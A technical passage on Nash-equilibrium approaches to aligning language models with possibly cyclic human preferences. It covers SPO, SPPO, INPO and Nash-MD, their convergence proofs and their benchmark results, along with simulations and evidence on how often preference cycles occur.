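The challenger in the first row gives only responses of one kind, in their original proportions. Its divergence depends only on how common that kind is overall, so the bound is much more useful for broad kinds of behaviour than for exact wordings. A guarantee on the gap itself has to hold against every response, including the rarest.

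Published experiments use far fewer rounds. SPPO and INPO each ran for three, although a comparison in *COMAL* ran for 42. After three rounds, the bound gives no guarantee against any challenger more than 1.5 nats from the starting model. This includes any challenger that always gives the same response, if the starting model gives that response less than 22% of the time.

A round here ends whenever the developer measures the payoffs again, so training that makes new comparisons at every gradient step could contain thousands of rounds. The bound also describes the worst case. Swamy and colleagues prove that when one option beats all the others by a clear margin, the gap of Hedge's average shrinks roughly like 1/T instead of 1/√T. But that faster bound grows in proportion to the number of options, so it is useless when the options are whole responses, because there are too many of them.

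### SPO: the win rate as a reward

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), introduced by Swamy and colleagues, rewards each piece of behaviour by the proportion of comparisons it wins against the model's recent behaviour, and passes that reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The practical version compares new behaviour with a queue of 10 to 100 recent examples. For a language model, the theoretical version reduces to Hedge with win rates as payoffs, but the experiments used small choice problems and simulated control tasks, not language models.

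The smallest test had three options and three groups of judges. Each group ranked the options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the Nash policy across a range of group sizes. A rival method that repeatedly refit a reward model usually ended up choosing only one option.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and the judge compared finishing positions. Each direction lost to those up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the circle, and within a slice the judge preferred positions further from the centre. A Nash policy would spread its finishing points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's finishing point swept round in full circles, so its policy averaged over training was roughly the Nash policy.

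SPO also did well when the preferences had no cycle. On control tasks where the judge preferred the run with the higher true reward, it learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the judge's answers at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, perhaps because a fitted reward model averages out the noise.

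They also give an example in which a single round of RLHF or DPO misses the Nash policy. Judges prefer a to b with probability 0.7 and always prefer b to c and c to a. The Nash policy is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6). If all pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put b first, c second and a last. Starting from a uniform policy, fine-tuning on those scores makes c more likely than a at any penalty weight, whereas the Nash policy makes a 2.5 times as likely as c. Swamy and colleagues suggest that RLHF or DPO might still reach the Nash policy on average if the developer repeats it often enough with fresh comparisons.

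### SPPO: fitting each response to its win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, applied the idea to language models. They developed their method independently of SPO and call it SPPO. In an exact Hedge step, the logarithm of π(y)/πₜ(y) equals η times the win rate of y, minus ln Z. DPO and IPO remove the unknown ln Z by comparing two responses. SPPO replaces it with η/2 and fits each response separately, by minimising the average of

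(ln[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − η · (win rate of y against πₜ − ½))².

For small steps, η/2 is a good approximation of ln Z. In the running example, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, the approximation gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.505. Fitting each response to its own target is also meant to prevent likelihood displacement, because a response that wins more than half the time should become more likely.

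Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks like 1/√T if each round finds the exact minimum and the step size η is of order 1/√T. Their experiments used η = 1,000, which makes the targets impossible to meet. Suppose responses with a win rate of at least 0.6 make up a fifth of the model's output. The target is for each of them to become at least e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, but their combined probability can grow at most fivefold. Training stops long before the policy gets near such targets, so each round was probably closer to a short run of ordinary gradient ascent on the win rate than to a Hedge step. Wu and colleagues also describe SPPO as related to policy-gradient methods.

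The SPPO experiments started from two open models already trained to follow instructions, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 new prompts. The judge was PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two responses directly and can therefore represent preference cycles. SPPO estimated win rates from all five responses but trained only on the best and the worst.

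The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores. The table gives win rates for Mistral 7B in per cent, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
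| Repeated IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |

Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 38.8% over three rounds of SPPO. On school mathematics problems, Mistral's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with DPO and to 37.5% with IPO, but rose to 42.7% with SPPO. SPPO's average over six academic benchmarks peaked in the second round and then fell slightly.

The ranking was different under PairRM, the judge that defined the game during training. Every method's newer models beat its older ones, and in the third round IPO's model beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long responses. IPO's answers grew from about 1,700 characters to 2,760, while SPPO's grew to 2,160. IPO did worst with the outside judge despite doing best with PairRM. A Nash policy for PairRM would also exploit such biases, because its guarantee covers only the judge used in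 training.

### INPO: self-play with a fixed reference

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, which is the model at the start of training. Their method is called INPO. In the notation used here, the update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · win rate of y against πₜ),

where ∝ means equal after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. When τ is zero, this is the plain Hedge step. Otherwise, each round also pulls the model part of the way back towards the reference.

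Estimating win rates takes many comparisons, because the judge has to compare each response with several others. INPO avoids this in the same way as IPO. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, define

h(y₊, y₋) = ln[π(y₊)/π(y₋)] − ητ · ln[π_ref(y₊)/π_ref(y₋)] − (1−ητ) · ln[πₜ(y₊)/πₜ(y₋)].

The loss then has the same form as IPO's, the average of (h(y₊, y₋) − η/2)². Zhang and colleagues prove that its exact minimizer is the update above, provided both responses are random samples from the current policy.

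The average policy's gap, which now includes the penalties, provably shrinks like 1/√T. The last iterate also provably approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game if the step size η shrinks over time. The KL divergence between them is at most 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is at least 1. The experiments used a step size of 200 and τ of about 0.0017, so ητ was one third. With that τ, the KL bound takes more than 11 million rounds to fall below one nat. The result does show that a fixed reference can make the final policy settle, which plain Hedge does not guarantee.

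The experiments also selected pairs in a way the proof does not allow. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons picked the best and the worst. Zhang and colleagues trained on a pair only if the best response also beat the worst directly. In these pairs, the label always marks the best response as the winner, so the loss has the same target for the change in log-ratio whether the preference is strong or weak.

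Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on a version of Llama 3 8B trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The judge in the table below was a model that compares two responses directly. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical questions. Both columns show win rates in per cent.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Repeated DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 |
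| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO with τ = 0 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 |

The fixed reference accounts for only about one point of INPO's lead over SPPO. With τ = 0, INPO approximates the same Hedge step as SPPO, yet it scored almost nine points higher on AlpacaEval. This version of INPO is also essentially the repeated IPO that did worse than SPPO on Mistral 7B, so two groups ranked nearly the same pair of methods in opposite orders. The differences probably come more from the starting models, judges, step sizes and selection of responses than from the theory behind the updates.

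INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval when a reward model replaced the pairwise judge. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. But the two judges also differ in accuracy, so the result does not show that cyclic preferences caused the difference. INPO's lead over SPPO was smaller, 41.8% to 39.2%, when both started from the version of Llama 3 8B already trained on preferences.

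### Adjusted margins and more players

Later work kept the self-play loop and changed the payoffs or the opponents. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's preference margins according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. The adjusted margins are not plain win rates, so SPPO's guarantee does not automatically apply.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and fit too narrow a range of preferences. In their game, each of n policies competes with all the others. The update multiplies the geometric mean of the other policies by the exponential of η times the average win rate against them. If all the policies share one judge, the average over rounds approaches a Nash policy at the usual 1/√T rate. This adds little to the two-player result. Policies that start out identical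 stay identical, by the same argument as with two players, and the update then becomes the ordinary Hedge step.

The practical version instead uses earlier versions of the same model as opponents. Its loss measures change from a weighted combination of those versions, which should slow down abrupt shifts. Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results. Their method had win rates of 57.3% on AlpacaEval and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1% and 48.0% for INPO. During training, a reward model scored each response on its own, so the training preferences could not contain a cycle. The experiment therefore cannot show whether extra opponents help with cycles.

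Another experiment gave each policy a different judge. The three resulting models had win rates between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. No convergence guarantee applies to this setup, because one policy's gain is no longer another's loss. This is a limitation for alignment, since a developer may well want separate judges for helpfulness and safety.

### Why developers ship the last model

SPO's practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and INPO returns the last one. The average includes early, weaker models. After so few rounds, this is a bigger problem than storage, the usual objection to using the average, since keeping three models is not difficult.

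The SPPO results for Llama 3 8B allow a comparison between the average policy in the theorem and the final model. The average covers the three policies that generated the training data, which are the starting model and the models after rounds one and two. Without the length correction, they won 22.6%, 31.7% and 36.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A mixture's win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of its members' win rates, so the mixture would win 30.1%, compared with 39.9% for the final model. As long as each round improves the policy, the last iterate is the better choice. The average becomes attractive only once the policy starts to cycle, and three rounds are too few to tell whether it will.

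A mixture of policies is itself a policy, so a developer could in principle train one new model to imitate it. This would add another approximation, and the guarantee would then depend on how closely the model imitated the mixture.

### Solving the game when the model answers

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids the storage problem by solving a much smaller game for each prompt. An unchanged model writes 64 responses, and a judge compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons. The method then computes a Nash policy over those responses and samples the answer from it. It has two versions: Best-of-Nash, which solves the game exactly by linear programming, and Nash Mirror Descent, which runs a variant of multiplicative weights and returns the average iterate.

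Averaging is easy here because each policy is only a list of 64 probabilities. With a uniform starting policy over the 64 options, D is at most 4.2 nats, so the ordinary Hedge bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 830 rounds. Each round is a small calculation on a table of results the judge has already produced.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both versions on a Llama 3 8B model without preference training, using 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Another language model compared the answers with the datasets' reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

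| Dataset | Unchanged model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

With 100 prompts, the differences between the two versions are too small to mean much, but the gains over the unchanged model are large. On the summaries, both versions also matched a copy of the model trained with DPO.

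The theory gives weaker guarantees for responses outside the sample. For Best-of-Nash, Hosseini and colleagues bound the true gap by 3εC, where ε is the judge's typical error and C is one over the probability of the model's least likely response. They prove that, in the worst case, no method of this kind can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound requires at least 4C · ln(2/ε) samples. With ε = 0.1, 64 samples are enough only if the model gives every possible response at least 19% of the time, which no language model does on an open-ended prompt.

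These methods can substitute for the average policy among the responses that the model samples, but they need 64 responses and about 2,000 comparisons for every answer. They cannot produce a good response that the model almost never gives. Fine-tuning can make such a response more common over several rounds if the response appears in the training data often enough for the judge to reward it.

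## Iterated fine-tuning when preferences form a cycle

The guarantee for self-play applies to the average of all the policies, and the final policy can behave very differently from that average. When the Nash policy has full support, as in the running example, every exact round of multiplicative weights moves the model further from it.

### A hundred rounds of the running example

The table continues the earlier calculation, using exact rounds of IPO with η = 1 and starting from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The Nash policy is about (0.36, 0.27, 0.36). The average includes only the policies that produced the comparisons, so it leaves out the newest one.

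| Rounds | Last policy (a, b, c) | Its duality gap | Its KL divergence from Nash | Average policy (a, b, c) | Its duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.23, 0.13, 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.30, 0.21, 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.06, 0.34, 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.83, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.34, 0.24, 0.42 | 0.06 |
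| 80 | 0.02, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.57, 0.00, 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.42 | 0.04 |

The model first favours b, then c, then a, then b again, and each swing is wider than the one before. The probability of b reaches 0.67 after 33 rounds, drops to 0.02 after 54, climbs to 0.82 after 75 and is down to 0.004 by round 100. If a developer stopped after 60 rounds, the model would give response a with probability 0.83, but after 20 more rounds it would almost never give that response.

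The last policy's duality gap goes up and down, because a policy halfway between two extremes is harder to beat than either. The gap is slightly lower after 100 rounds than at the start, but the KL divergence from the Nash policy rises in every round.

### Why each round moves away

The proof takes four steps. Let π* be a Nash policy with full support, and let Zₜ be the rescaling factor when the payoffs are the margins Mπₜ.

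1. The change in KL(π*, π) during a round is the average of ln(πₜ(y)/πₜ₊₁(y)), weighted by π*.
2. In an exact round, ln(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η · (Mπₜ)(y) − ln Zₜ. The change is therefore ln Zₜ − η · π*ᵀMπₜ.
3. No response has a positive or negative margin against a full-support Nash policy, so π*ᵀMπₜ is zero, and only ln Zₜ is left.
4. Zₜ is the average of exp(η · margin) under the current policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average margin is the policy's margin against itself, which is zero, so Zₜ is at least 1 and ln Zₜ is at least 0.

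The change is zero only if all the margins are equal, which here means the model is already at the Nash policy. In the first round of the example, Z₁ is 1.0046 and the divergence rises by 0.0046, from 0.1220 to 0.1267. For small steps, the rise is about η²V/2, where V is the variance of the payoffs under the current policy.

The third step relies on the Nash policy having full support. If the Nash policy gives some responses zero probability, it can have a positive margin over the current policy, and the term −η · π*ᵀMπₜ then pulls the model towards the Nash policy. When one response beats every other by majority, this pull normally outweighs the drift away from that policy.

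The same algebra explains how the average can improve while the last policy gets worse. Adding up the second step over T rounds gives the margin of any response y over the average policy:

[ln(πT₊₁(y)/π₁(y)) + total rise in KL(π*, π)] / (ηT).

After 100 rounds, the first term for a is ln(0.57/0.2), or 1.04, and the total rise is 0.83. Dividing their sum by 100 gives a margin of 0.019, which explains the gap of 0.04. The average approaches the Nash policy as long as the divergence grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

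In the example it eventually does. Once the swings are wide, each crossing from one extreme to the next adds about η/2 times the margin between the two responses, for a total of about 0.55 per lap. The laps also keep getting longer. Response c peaks after 9, 45 and 89 rounds, so the first full lap takes 36 rounds and the second 44.

*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) points out that with a fixed step size, the standard analysis bounds regret per round only to the order of the step size, which leaves open whether the average converges. For a related method, gradient descent with a fixed step size, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that in games with two options per player, the strategies move away from equilibrium while regret per round still goes to zero.

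### Closed orbits and outward spirals

As the step size η shrinks towards zero, the update approaches a continuous-time process that biologists call the replicator dynamics. Each round moves the policy a distance proportional to η but raises its KL divergence from a full-support Nash policy by only η²V/2, so in the limit the divergence stays constant.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, used this constant to prove that such learning never settles. In any two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof also uses the fact that the motion preserves volume when measured by the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. A small cloud of starting points can therefore change shape but can never shrink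 to a point. The result holds for a family of learning rules, including a smooth form of gradient ascent.

With one model and three responses, the orbits close exactly. Policies at a given KL divergence from the Nash policy form a single loop around it. The policy must stay on its loop, which contains no fixed points, so it returns to its starting point.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also treat games without a full-support equilibrium. Options that no equilibrium uses die out, and play then cycles among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player sticks to one option. For fine-tuning, this means a cycle among mediocre responses won't last if a majority prefers some other response to each of them.

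Real training takes steps of finite size, which turn the loops into outward spirals. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the update moves away from a full-support equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one option has a probability of almost zero. They found the same behaviour with step sizes that decrease over time, so taking smaller steps in later rounds does not reliably prevent it.

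Cheung independently proved the result for fixed steps. The argument is by contradiction. If the KL divergence always stayed below some bound, the policy would remain in a region that excludes both the boundary and a neighbourhood of the Nash policy. In that region the divergence rises by at least a fixed positive amount each round, so it would eventually exceed the bound.

A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the Nash policy of the running example, one lap takes about 30/η rounds. Each lap multiplies the KL divergence by about 3.7 when η = 1, 1.48 when η = 0.3, and 1.14 when η = 0.1.

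Cheung also shows that in two-player games with a unique full-support equilibrium and small steps, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall below any given positive level and repeatedly rise back above a fixed level. A response that a model has almost stopped giving may therefore return many rounds later, which is a problem for a developer who thinks training has removed it.

This return depends on exact payoffs. A developer estimates payoffs from sampled responses, and a response that is never sampled receives no payoff. When b has a probability of 0.004, five samples for a prompt include it less than 2% of the time. Without b, the samples show only that a beats c, and the model may drift towards always giving a, although judges would prefer b nine times out of ten. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that a randomised version of the update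 also drifts to the boundary. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves a stronger theorem about extreme play that applies to almost all zero-sum games, but not to classical rock-paper-scissors.

### Simulations of IPO, SPPO and DPO

The running example comes from the *COMAL* paper, in which Liu and colleagues simulated several fine-tuning methods on it from the same starting policy. They did one set of runs with exact payoffs and another with only sampled comparisons, using enough samples in each round that sampling error hardly mattered. IPO, SPPO and DPO, all run with η = 0.3, failed to settle.

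Iterated IPO spiralled outwards around the Nash policy, as the theory predicts. At η = 0.3, the first round raises the KL divergence by only 0.0004, and one cycle near the Nash policy takes about 100 rounds, so the effect would be easy to miss in a short run.

SPPO behaved almost identically. It approximates the logarithm of the rescaling factor as η/2. With win rates as payoffs, the exact value is η/2 plus the amount by which the KL divergence rises in that round. The approximation is therefore off by 0.0004 in the first round, far too little to change the path.

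Iterated DPO went to greater extremes. Liu and colleagues saw it move between policies that each gave a single response almost all the time. Their tentative explanation is that a round of DPO ends close to a deterministic policy, such as always giving c. Judges then prefer a to c in the new comparisons, so the next round ends close to always giving a, and so on around the cycle.

That explanation requires very large steps, but an exact round of DPO at η = 0.3 takes a fairly small one. With the best-fitting scores given earlier, the first round raises the probability of c only from 0.30 to 0.36. Large jumps in a single round would need another cause, such as an optimiser that overshoots or a rarely sampled pair whose few labels all happen to agree.

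DPO can also reach the extremes gradually. At the Nash policy, every response wins half its comparisons, so DPO doesn't change the policy. Near the Nash policy, iterated DPO with fresh comparisons spirals outwards as IPO would with four times the step size. At η = 0.3, its KL divergence grows by a factor of nearly 5 per lap, compared with 1.48 for IPO.

With the step sizes that developers choose, exact IPO would also jump between responses. At η = 100, the first round puts almost all the probability on c, and the second puts 99% on a.

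A real language model showed no such jumps. Liu and colleagues also ran iterated IPO for up to 42 rounds on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model improved quickly at first, then fell behind models trained with the other iterative methods while its answers grew rapidly longer. Its final version beat the starting model 67.3% of the time, the same rate as its best version, so it had probably not begun to cycle. This growth in length looks more like exploitation of the judge's bias toward longer answers than like a preference cycle.

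### How often preferences are cyclic

Whether this matters in practice depends on how common cycles are, and there is little evidence about that. Papers usually cite old psychological studies. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cite Kenneth May's work from 1954 and Amos Tversky's from 1969 as evidence that human choices do not always follow a consistent order. These studies show that cycles can occur, but they don't measure how often cycles occur when people compare chatbot responses.

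In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) counted how often majority preferences form a cycle. They trained a separate reward model for each of the five attributes that people rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and treated the models as voters with equal weight. Four language models then wrote five responses each to every validation prompt, and the voters compared all 20 responses in pairs. The majority preferences contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

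A prompt counts toward the 57% if even one group of three responses is cyclic, and 20 responses contain 1,140 groups of three. If cyclic groups were scattered independently, a rate of only about one in 1,350 would produce the 57%. They are probably clustered, so the true rate could be a good deal higher, but most groups of three may still be consistent. If preferences among the 20 responses were completely random, practically every prompt would contain a cycle.

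The cycles were also unevenly spread across prompts. A third of prompts had between one and nine cycles, while 2.5% had at least a thousand. Pásztor and colleagues counted almost 19 million cycles, most of them between 10 and 14 responses long. The number of long cycles grows quickly once a few responses belong to overlapping cycles, so the total is a poor measure of how many disagreements caused them.

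The reward models used as voters are a weaker point. Each model gives every response a single score, so its own ranking can't contain a cycle, and the cycles come from pooling the rankings, as in the example of three people with different rankings. But the models agreed with held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, with helpfulness at 60%. Errors that large make the five rankings more random than the underlying human ratings, which tends to create cycles. Duplicate responses could add more cycles, because one of the four language models had collapsed to a stock refusal, and the formula for counting votes treats two identical responses as each preferred to the other.

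Sampling noise can make preferences look cyclic when they aren't. Suppose judges prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with probability 0.8. A dataset with one judgement per pair will show a cycle 16% of the time. If the three responses are equally good, it will show one 25% of the time. To tell a real cycle from noise, a researcher needs repeated judgements of the same pairs, and ordinary preference datasets rarely have them.

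If real cycles were common and strong, a preference model that can represent them should predict preferences clearly better than one that gives each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tested this by training both kinds on the same 80,000 comparisons, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. On RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the best of several responses, the single-score model scored 70.10%, the best version of the cyclic model 70.08%, and a hybrid of the two 70.95%. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the scores were 55.9%, 56.4% and 57.6%, in the same order.

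These small differences suggest that a single ranking captures most of what such a benchmark measures. The evidence is indirect, because a benchmark with known best answers already largely assumes a ranking. Cycles seem more likely in matters of taste, such as tone or the right amount of detail, where people weigh several qualities differently. The paper's clearest successes with cycles came from artificial data in which a different quality decided each comparison, so they don't show how often cycles occur naturally either.

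The strength of a cycle matters as well as its frequency. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by the same margin m, a lap near the Nash policy takes about 10.9/(ηm) rounds. With η = 1, this is about 65 rounds for two-thirds majorities and 109 for 60–40 splits. The formula assumes exact updates, so it cannot predict the length of a lap in a language model.

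## Nash-MD: a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model

Exact self-play spirals outwards in a preference cycle because its penalty measures distance from the current policy, which keeps moving. Munos and colleagues add a second penalty for moving away from a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training. This penalty changes the game into one with a single equilibrium, and the final policy can converge to it.

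### The penalised game

A player who chooses π against an opponent's π′ now receives

πᵀMπ′ − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref).

The anchor strength τ sets the penalty for each nat of distance from the reference model. At τ = 0.1, moving one nat further away increases the objective only if it raises the win rate by more than ten percentage points.

The opponent's penalty doesn't depend on π, so the player faces the same problem as a developer in one round of fine-tuning, with the reference in place of the current policy and τ in place of 1/η. The best reply is therefore the reference multiplied by exp(Mπ′/τ) and rescaled. At a symmetric equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

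π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((Mπ)(y)/τ) / Z.

Only one policy satisfies this equation. Suppose π and ρ both did:

1. Divide one equation by the other and take logarithms. Then ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) equals (M(π − ρ))(y)/τ plus a constant.
2. Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π).
3. The constant drops out because both policies sum to one. What remains on the right is (π − ρ)ᵀM(π − ρ)/τ, which is zero because M is antisymmetric.
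4. Both KL divergences must therefore be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy.

Munos and colleagues' proof that the solution is unique relies on the same cancellation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced in 1995 to describe players who usually, but not always, choose the better option.

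The equilibrium is generally not a Nash policy of the original game, but its definition limits how badly it can lose. No challenger can beat it once both policies' penalties are counted, so a challenger whose KL divergence from the reference is D beats it by a margin of at most τD in the original game. For example, a challenger that gives only one kind of response, which makes up 1% of the reference model's output, has a D of 4.6, so at τ = 0.01 its margin is at most 0.046. If a challenger always gives one exact wording, D can be hundreds of nats, and the limit is then too loose to be useful.

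### How the penalty reverses the spiral

Applying plain multiplicative weights to the penalised game gives the INPO update, with weights of 1 − ητ on the current policy and ητ on the reference. The pull towards the equilibrium is proportional to η and the outward drift is proportional to η², so the pull is larger than the drift when the step size η is small enough.

Near the equilibrium of the running example, one round multiplies the KL divergence from it by about

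(1 − ητ)² + 0.044η².

At a step size of η = 1, the divergence grows by about 4.4% per round without an anchor. With an anchor strength of τ = 0.1, it falls by about 15% per round, and any τ between about 0.023 and 1 is enough to make it fall. At τ = 0.1, the policy moves away from the equilibrium again once η exceeds about 3.7.

When ητ = 1, each update starts from the reference model alone, as when a developer goes back to the reference model every round and fine-tunes it on win rates against the latest model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that this procedure converges if τ is larger than a measure of how far the margins are from being differences between scores. In the running example, this measure is a third of the sum of the margins around the cycle, or 0.37. With a uniform reference, the procedure does not converge when τ is below about 0.21.

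### A different opponent

Nash-MD is the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose for the penalised game. MD stands for mirror descent, the family of optimisation methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, proportional to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Measure every response's win rate against this mixture.
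3. Take a multiplicative-weights step that starts from the mixture.

INPO also starts its step from the mixture, but it measures win rates against the current policy. A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities, so a response has zero probability in the mixture if it has zero probability under either policy. If the current policy is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), the reference is uniform, and ητ is one half, the mixture is about (0.13, 0.27, 0.60).

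The convergence proof shows why the opponent is the mixture. Let π* be the penalised equilibrium and m the mixture.

1. Replacing the current policy with the mixture multiplies the KL divergence from π* by at most 1 − ητ, apart from an extra term, ητ · [KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(m, π_ref)].
2. The multiplicative-weights step then adds at most η · (½ − win rate of π* against m) + 2η².
3. Added together, the extra term and the win-rate term equal −η times the amount by which π* beats m in the penalised game. This amount is never negative, because π* is the equilibrium, so both terms can be dropped.

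The penalties in the first step concern the mixture, so the win rate in the second has to concern it too. What remains is

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, πₜ) + 2η².

With a fixed step size, this bound levels off at 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink η over the rounds as 2/(τ(t + 2)), so the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last policy and doesn't get worse when the reference gives some responses very rarely. But it shrinks slowly, and guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 800 rounds at τ = 1 and 80,000 at τ = 0.1.

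### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested a version of Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a three-billion-parameter judge on 92,820 human comparisons, then fine-tuned a smaller model for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008. This version differs from the theory in several ways. It takes one ordinary gradient step at a time instead of solving each round exactly. It mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which is not the same as mixing whole responses. The reference's share of the opponent is a separate setting that stays fixed during training, whereas in the theorem it equals ητ and shrinks.

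PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google language model, then compared the finished models. Each win rate below comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Reference's share of the opponent | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
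| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Using a small share of the reference model improved results, but a large share made them worse. The dip at 0.25 is larger than the sampling error, so some of the differences probably come from chance variation between training runs.

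The model trained only against the starting model did worst, even at beating the starting model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the judge's opinion of that one opponent. Another possible reason is that a weak opponent soon loses nearly every comparison, which leaves little signal for distinguishing a good summary from an excellent one.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also tested an opponent whose parameters were a running average of earlier models' parameters. Every model trained this way lost to the best Nash-MD model, including those that used the averaged parameters. Averaging parameters may be a poor substitute for averaging policies.

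Every model in the table except RLHF had the same penalty for leaving the reference, including the self-play model, so the experiment tests the choice of opponent and doesn't test whether the penalty helps. Munos and colleagues caution against reading much into the comparison with RLHF, which used a separate reward model and a heavier penalty (τ = 0.05).

### Speed against bias

The last policy can converge without Nash-MD's special opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that when plain multiplicative weights starts from the reference and runs on the penalised game, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. The step size can stay fixed if it is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5).

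The table shows how many rounds this bound takes to shrink tenfold at the largest permitted step size. It also gives the penalised equilibrium of the running example for two reference policies, one uniform and one that chooses response a 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The duality gaps are for the original game, without penalties.

| τ | Rounds for a tenfold reduction | Equilibrium, uniform reference (a, b, c) | Gap | Equilibrium, skewed reference (a, b, c) | Gap |
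|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.32, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.070 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.680 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.37 | 0.059 | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.629 |
| 0.1 | 234 | 0.34, 0.28, 0.38 | 0.024 | 0.48, 0.41, 0.12 | 0.290 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | 0.021 |

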